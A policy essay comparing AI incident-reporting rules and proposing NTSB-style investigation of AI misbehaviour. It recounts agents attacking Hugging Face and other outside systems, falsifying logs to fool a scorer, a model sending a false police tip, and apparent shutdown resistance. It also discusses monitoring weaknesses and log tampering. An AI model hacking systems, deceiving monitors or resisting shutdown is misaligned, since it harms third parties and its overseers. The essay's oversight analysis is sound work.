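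Developers must do much more under the Code than under California law. After the first report, they must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must analyse the root cause and describe any related pattern of near misses, a subject that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. The European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and get access to the model to evaluate it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but has had this power only since 2 August 2026. The reports are generally confidential, so European law informs officials far more than the public.

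### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess them. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

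The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

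Each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the system that produced many false readings. Gujarat's auditors at least had to send their reports to a regulator, whereas under the accord the reports go to the company's board. An auditor could still find serious faults, and a conscientious board could act on them, but outsiders could not tell this from a lenient audit and a passive board.

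| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Catastrophic harm, some deaths and injuries, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or the environment; breaches of rights law | None defined |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code | None |
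| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | Board committee receives audit reports |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymous summary | Yearly report | Generally nothing | Nothing required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

### Three incidents under these rules

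California told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four definitions clearly support the state. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage to 41 servers was presumably far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the fourth definition applies. Some of the agents falsified logs to fool an automated scorer, which was deceptive. ExploitGym tested hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer probably doesn't apply. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the scorer is part of a test, not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and that small, obvious forgeries do not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But about 700 agents had just cooperated in attacking a real company, which some reasonable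 people would call a materially higher risk.

Under the European Code, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have been 25 July. But the Act exempts research and testing of a model before it goes on the market, and about 95% of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Signatories to the Code, however, are expected to manage risks throughout a model's development. It is unclear which should prevail when a test escapes the laboratory and damages a real company. The exemption makes sense for contained experiments, but it would be odd to extend it to this case.

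The Mythos 5 break-in, in which Claude published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database, would not meet California's thresholds for harm either. Whether it meets the test for deception depends on why the model acted. If Mythos 5 believed the internet was simulated, it did not deceive anyone at Anthropic. If it wrote a convenient falsehood that misled the monitor reading its reasoning, there is some case for reporting it. Anthropic replaced its explanation about six weeks after its first report, and still did not claim that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest. A 15-day reporting deadline is of little use when the duty to report depends on a motive the developer may not know for months, if ever.

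The European definition is easier to apply here because it depends on the harm. Fifteen outside systems ran the package and one leaked credentials, so officials could debate whether the breach was "serious" without first determining what the model believed. Anthropic had identified the incident by 24 July. If the Code applied, its report was due by 29 July, a day before Anthropic told the public.

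The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have to be reported under either law. It injured nobody, and neither law requires developers to report an incident just because it could have caused harm. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, is also a smaller model and may fall below California's computing threshold.

The accord's phrase about accessing systems "in unintended ways" describes the first two incidents well and might cover the third. The accord therefore has the broadest description of misbehaviour of any of these documents, but it is the only one that doesn't require anyone to report it.

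### Amendments and federal law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report certain incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have been much more likely to qualify. Pho recalls that eight of California's members of Congress urged caution in 2024 because the dangers were "hypothetical".

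In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the state's rules to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). No such amendment appears to have become law by early December. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update which models and developers the law covers, but it does not have to consider how the law defines an incident.

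The federal government could still displace the state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called on Congress to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute that does. Under SB 53, California can also let developers follow federal rules on reporting critical safety incidents in place of its own, if a federal law or guidance document sets equivalent or stricter ones. The White House Accord would not qualify, because it contains no rules on reporting incidents.

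### The case against broader duties

The most practical objection to a broad reporting duty is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found four serious incidents among them. If every flag led to a report, officials would read more than two million reports for each serious incident. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

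A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. It could cover any case in which a model enters an outsider's system without permission, or deceives or threatens a real person while pursuing a task. Perhaps a few dozen such cases from 2026 are publicly known, depending on how one counts repeated runs of the same test. There are surely undisclosed cases too, but even ten times the known number would be far fewer than the 2,836 notifications that the children's guardian in New South Wales received in a year. The duty should not depend on the model's motives, because a developer can usually confirm a break-in long before it can explain why the model did it.

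Publishing an incident can also help attackers. If a developer describes how its agent got into a company's servers, others may try the same route before the company has closed it. This is a good reason to delay some technical details, but a weak reason to withhold the report from officials or to hide the incident indefinitely. Security researchers usually give the owner of a faulty system time to repair it before they publish, and Google's own Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. In the Gemini cases the weaknesses were a guessable password and exposed credentials, which a company can usually replace within hours, and Google did not cite security as its reason for silence.

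The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, since SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when they discover one. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described this effect in 1985. In their model, a seller decides whether to test its product, and buyers can't see whether it has. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes the result. If the law requires sellers to disclose every result, a silent seller can credibly claim that it never tested, so some sellers choose not to test.

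The model leaves out a strong reason for developers to search for misbehaviour, which is to fix their AI systems before the next incident. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts even though SB 53 was already in force. But the law's definitions are so narrow that Anthropic would not have had to report most of what it might find, so the search is weak evidence of what a developer would do under a broad duty to report.

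Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring developers to search for incidents as well as report them. Each developer would have to state every quarter how many transcripts it had searched, how it had searched them, and how many reportable incidents it had found, even if there were none. In Dye's example, the 40 developers with something to hide were safe because they looked the same as the 50 with nothing to report. A compulsory statement would force them either to disclose or to lie to the state. It would also reveal which developers had barely looked. The penalty for a false statement or a missing search would have to be much larger than $1 million, and officials would need enough access to the transcripts to have a real chance of catching violations.

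## Air accident investigation and proposals for an AI equivalent

Even if the law required developers to report every serious incident, somebody would still have to investigate them. American reformers usually want a body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil air crashes and serious accidents in other transport. The NTSB relies heavily on help from the companies it investigates, but those companies don't decide what it concludes or publishes.

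### How the NTSB works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety rules for aircraft, approves designs and inspects factories, so its own mistakes may contribute to a crash. In 1975 Congress therefore made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The president nominates the NTSB's five members, the Senate confirms them, and public money funds the board's work.

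The NTSB can investigate an accident without the airline's consent. Airlines must report accidents immediately and preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge of them. Investigators can enter premises, test parts, copy records and subpoena witnesses.

After the staff have collected and analysed the facts, the members vote on the "probable cause", which is the NTSB's formal finding of why the accident happened. The NTSB publishes its report and puts much of the supporting evidence, such as interview transcripts and test results, in a public file. Some evidence stays private. For example, the NTSB cannot legally release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

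People suing for damages over an accident can't use the NTSB's report as evidence, so companies have less to fear from helping with the investigation. Courts do generally admit the investigators' separate factual reports, so victims can still use the measurements and interviews, though not the NTSB's conclusions. At Michigan State, by contrast, the university's lawyers kept the evidence itself from the public for years.

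The NTSB can recommend fixes but cannot order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, but it can refuse them.

### Help from the manufacturer

No public agency could employ experts on every part of every aircraft. The NTSB therefore invites organisations with useful knowledge to become "parties" to an investigation. These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and some of the unions, and the FAA takes part by right. The parties supply engineers, who help collect facts under the NTSB's direction. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and victims' families can't be parties.

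The NTSB (2024) told Boeing in a letter that it had used this system for decades because it was the most effective way to investigate major accidents, but that "no outside entities participate in our analysis". A party can submit its own view of the cause. The NTSB puts these submissions in the public file, where readers can compare them with its conclusions.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. Fortune (2024) reported that the pilots landed safely. Two days later, Boeing signed its agreement to become a party to the investigation.

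Investigators found that four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Workers had removed the panel at Boeing's factory so that a supplier could repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal either, so investigators could not have obtained a record even with a subpoena. In March the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the 25 people on the team that worked on the doors. Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards.

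On 25 June a senior Boeing executive, Elizabeth Lund, gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about possible causes. The agreement prohibited both, because the NTSB wants those involved in an investigation to speak "with one voice" until it has finished. Some of what Lund said was inaccurate or new to the NTSB. A week earlier, Boeing's chief engineer had said that a separate incident had nothing to do with design or manufacturing, although the NTSB was still investigating it and had not ruled out either.

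The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation but kept it as a party, cutting off its access to the information investigators were producing and its right to question other participants at an August hearing. In *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the NTSB said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at the hearing and would give details of the disclosures to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating the company. Swezey, in *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*, quotes Boeing as regretting comments "intended to make clear our responsibility in the accident".

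Lund had described the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work on the panel. The NTSB objected that it was looking for the cause of the accident. In June 2025 the NTSB found that Boeing had failed to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective oversight by the FAA had contributed. The FAA would have found it harder to conclude that its own oversight was ineffective.

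A similar rule would have stopped Anthropic from announcing in July 2026 that its models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation. It would also have stopped OpenAI from publishing its own account on the same day as METR's. But if a developer cannot speak publicly, other companies might not learn that they are exposed to the same attack, so the investigators would have to warn them and publish the basic facts quickly. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, without stating a cause.

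### Can the NTSB trust its helpers?

The main criticism of the party system is that the engineers who know most about an aircraft often work for the company that may have to pay for the accident. In a 2000 study for the NTSB, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded that this conflict of interest could threaten the integrity of some investigations, especially those of complex accidents likely to lead to large lawsuits. RAND recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts, for instance from universities and government laboratories.

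A Boeing engineer can influence an investigation without lying. He might suggest tests that are likely to clear the design, and the NTSB's staff may not know enough to suggest better ones. Boeing also learns facts that could help it prepare for lawsuits, while the victims' families have to wait.

The other parties are a partial remedy. A pilots' union has a strong reason to question a manufacturer that blames the crew. An AI investigation could likewise admit the developer, the victim and any contractor that built the test, so that they could challenge each other's accounts. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, could each have checked the other's account of why Claude had internet access. This would help much less with questions about training, since only the developer's staff would know the answers.

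### METR's framework

METR published its own proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

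Different questions need different kinds of access:

| What investigators want to know | Access that would help |
|---|---|
| Which models acted, in what conditions and with which safeguards | Complete transcripts or the original environment; interviews with staff |
| How the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded | Complete transcripts, including the reasoning |
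| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Permission to run the models in similar situations |
| Whether training reinforced the behaviour, and whether it appeared suddenly | Searches of the training data, and ideally retraining without parts of it |
| Whether the planned fixes would deal with the cause | Permission to run the models; interviews with staff |

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood left out the last three rows, along with safeguards.

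Investigators would search the training data by describing a behaviour to an AI model and having it count similar cases. This could show that the behaviour was common in training, but not that training caused it. For stronger evidence, METR suggests ablation, in which researchers remove some of the data, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. Retraining a leading model from the beginning would be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model, which might not behave the same way.

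Because a full investigation would be slow, METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts, much like the NTSB's preliminary report.

The framework also covers how to share findings. Under METR's agreements so far, the developer chooses what to remove from a report. Liam Byrne's committee could ask only Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report, because METR had no right to supply it. The NTSB has more control, because federal law lets it give trade secrets to a congressional committee that requests them on a matter within the committee's responsibility. The NTSB can also publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections.

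METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on AI agent attacks on 30 September. He said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also covered the Hugging Face attack, similar risks across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. The senators had also invited Sam Altman, but he declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators therefore heard about OpenAI's models from an organisation that OpenAI had allowed to see only part of the evidence. TechSpot reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal had already written to Altman to ask about the limits on outside investigators, among other things.

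### What developers should record

Investigators can rerun a model only if the developer has kept it, and they cannot reconstruct an incident without knowing what information the agent had. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and companies that deploy agents, keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools.

Their examples show why a transcript alone may not be enough. A programming agent may leave a bug unfixed because the software around it cut off part of an error message. A customer service agent may give poor advice because a limit on database requests prevented it from retrieving a customer's orders. In both cases the transcript might look like carelessness by the model, and an investigator would need the tool's records to find the cause.

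Developers also need to record changes to their systems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI thought several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem. Testing that explanation requires a record of every change and a copy of the earlier versions.

Investigators also need records of what the people in charge did. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme from aviation that classifies causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision and the organisation itself. An agent's attack on Hugging Face would be the unsafe act, but the decision on 27 June to leave the test running belongs under supervision. To examine that decision, investigators would need the alert, the staff's messages and the name of whoever made it.

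The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies after certain incidents to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic measurements of what a system is doing), according to Rep. Lieu's office. If the duty began only after an incident, some records might never have been kept, or staff might already have erased them, as happened with the agents' first message board at OpenAI.

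### Proposals for a board

The United States has tried a weaker version of the NTSB for digital incidents. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported that President Biden had ordered the creation of a board, modelled on the NTSB, to review serious cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022, with members from government and industry but no subpoena power. In 2024 it severely criticised Microsoft's security after hackers had read US officials' email. A board without subpoena power can therefore still reach an unwelcome finding when a company cooperates. The Department of Homeland Security had proposed establishing the board in law in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress did not pass the bill. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese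 hackers' attacks on American phone companies.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, one of several proposals that year to establish an AI board more firmly, would have the Commerce Secretary set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. AIP's page on the bill, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors.

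A September bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a body closer to the NTSB. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one political party. The board would employ engineers and forensic experts, could subpoena witnesses, and would make no findings of legal fault. It would examine attacks, near misses, and gaps in federal regulation.

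Markey's board would review AI attacks that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face might count as critical infrastructure, because American officials use the term broadly enough to include much of the technology industry, but a lawyer could dispute this. The board probably wouldn't review Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want investigations to open only on clear triggers and to stay "bound to the incident", Common Dreams reports. Under their proposal, one agency would take priority over others, protect confidential information and bring in outside experts such as METR. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) instead calls for the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. A board limited to a single incident, as METR was at OpenAI, might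 miss a wider pattern, but a board with no limits could demand almost anything from a developer. A workable compromise would be to require a particular incident to open each investigation, then let the board demand records of similar behaviour.

In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). None of these bills appears to have become law by early December.

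Opponents of new laws think the government should use existing ones. At a House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the law could hold people responsible for carelessness because they had designed the tests, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Eric Burlison also worried that rules taking two or three years to write would be out of date when they took effect.

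Chilson is right about the human decisions, but a court can't judge whether people were careless unless someone establishes what they knew. Burlison's objection is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a board. An AI board's powers to collect evidence need not depend on how a model works, just as the NTSB's don't depend on how an aircraft works.

A president would find it harder to abolish a board created by Congress than one that existed only by executive order. But a statute would not make the board entirely safe from politicians. In May 2025, President Trump removed an NTSB member, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

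### What law could supply

Unlike plane crashes, which are hard to hide, AI incidents can go unnoticed for months. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Johnson reported in September that, according to Australia's prime minister, the company notified the government only on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox. A law could have required OpenAI to notify a named official promptly once it knew. A law could also require developers to search for incidents, but it can't ensure that their searches are reliable.

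Giving investigators control of the evidence is largely a legal problem. NTSB investigators can lock the wreckage in a hangar, whereas OpenAI chose which transcripts METR saw. A board could order a developer to preserve its records, and could copy them and search the company's systems. It could also order the developer to let investigators run a withdrawn model, such as the prototype OpenAI encrypted after the attack on Hugging Face. The developer would have to keep the instructions and software used with the model too, because the model may behave differently without them.

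A permanent archive of customers' conversations with AI agents would be an obvious target for thieves, because the conversations may contain medical or business secrets. Developers could keep all records of internal tests for several years, but keep customers' records for that long only when an incident or complaint justified it.

Law could also deal with most of the cost. Suppose investigators re-run a model 100 times with the original evidence and 100 times with altered evidence, and the change has no effect on a true rate of harmful action of 45%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about

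√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 7 percentage points

so the investigators could easily miss a real effect of 10 points. To halve this noise they would need four times as many runs, or 800 in all. Each could involve a transcript with hundreds of earlier actions. Congress could make the developer supply the computing, or fund the board well enough to pay for it. The work could take place on the developer's own machines, so that its trade secrets never left the building.

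Even then, the investigators would need to confirm that the developer had given them the right model. They could feed it the original transcript and measure the probability it assigned to each recorded action. A different model would usually assign lower probabilities. This check would not catch a small change to the model, so the board would do better to secure a copy early.

The rule on lawsuits needs more thought. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and is seeking an order against further unauthorised access. If every finding by an AI board could be used as evidence in such cases, developers would have more reason to resist the board. But someone whose data an agent has read may have no other evidence. Congress could copy the NTSB's arrangement by keeping the board's conclusions out of claims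 for damages while letting victims use the facts it establishes.

### What needs technical work

Aircraft have flight recorders that survive crashes, but the recordings can still be lost. The cockpit recorder on the 737 MAX 9 kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. Congress later required airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours.

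A worse problem with AI records is that the agent under investigation may be able to falsify them, as some of OpenAI's agents did. According to its list of publications, METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems. That month it also reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

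A developer could use existing technology to send an investigation board a digital fingerprint of each log as its computers write it. If anyone later changed the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. However, this would not reveal a log that was false or incomplete from the start. Engineers would also have to put the recorder where agents can't reach it, and test that protection against models that are increasingly good at breaking into computer systems.

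The least developed part of AI incident investigation is working out why a model acted as it did. An NTSB engineer can examine a broken component and draw on decades of research into how metal fails. Aditya and Gerson, who study how to diagnose model behaviour, imagine a coding agent that puts a fault in the software that monitors it. This looks like sabotage but could be a mistake, and the two would call for very different fixes.

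Researchers have already found cases where a model's behaviour looked worse than it was. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that resisted being shut down, apparently to protect itself. The model was in fact confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown, and it stopped resisting when researchers told it which instruction took priority. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro looked deceptive when it broke a rule limiting it to one tool, but it stopped breaking the rule once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed.

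A subpoena can't settle questions like these, and more people would believe a wrong guess from an official investigator than one from a company. The NTSB closes some cases without determining a cause. An AI board would probably have to do so often in its early years, and Congress should not treat that as a failure.
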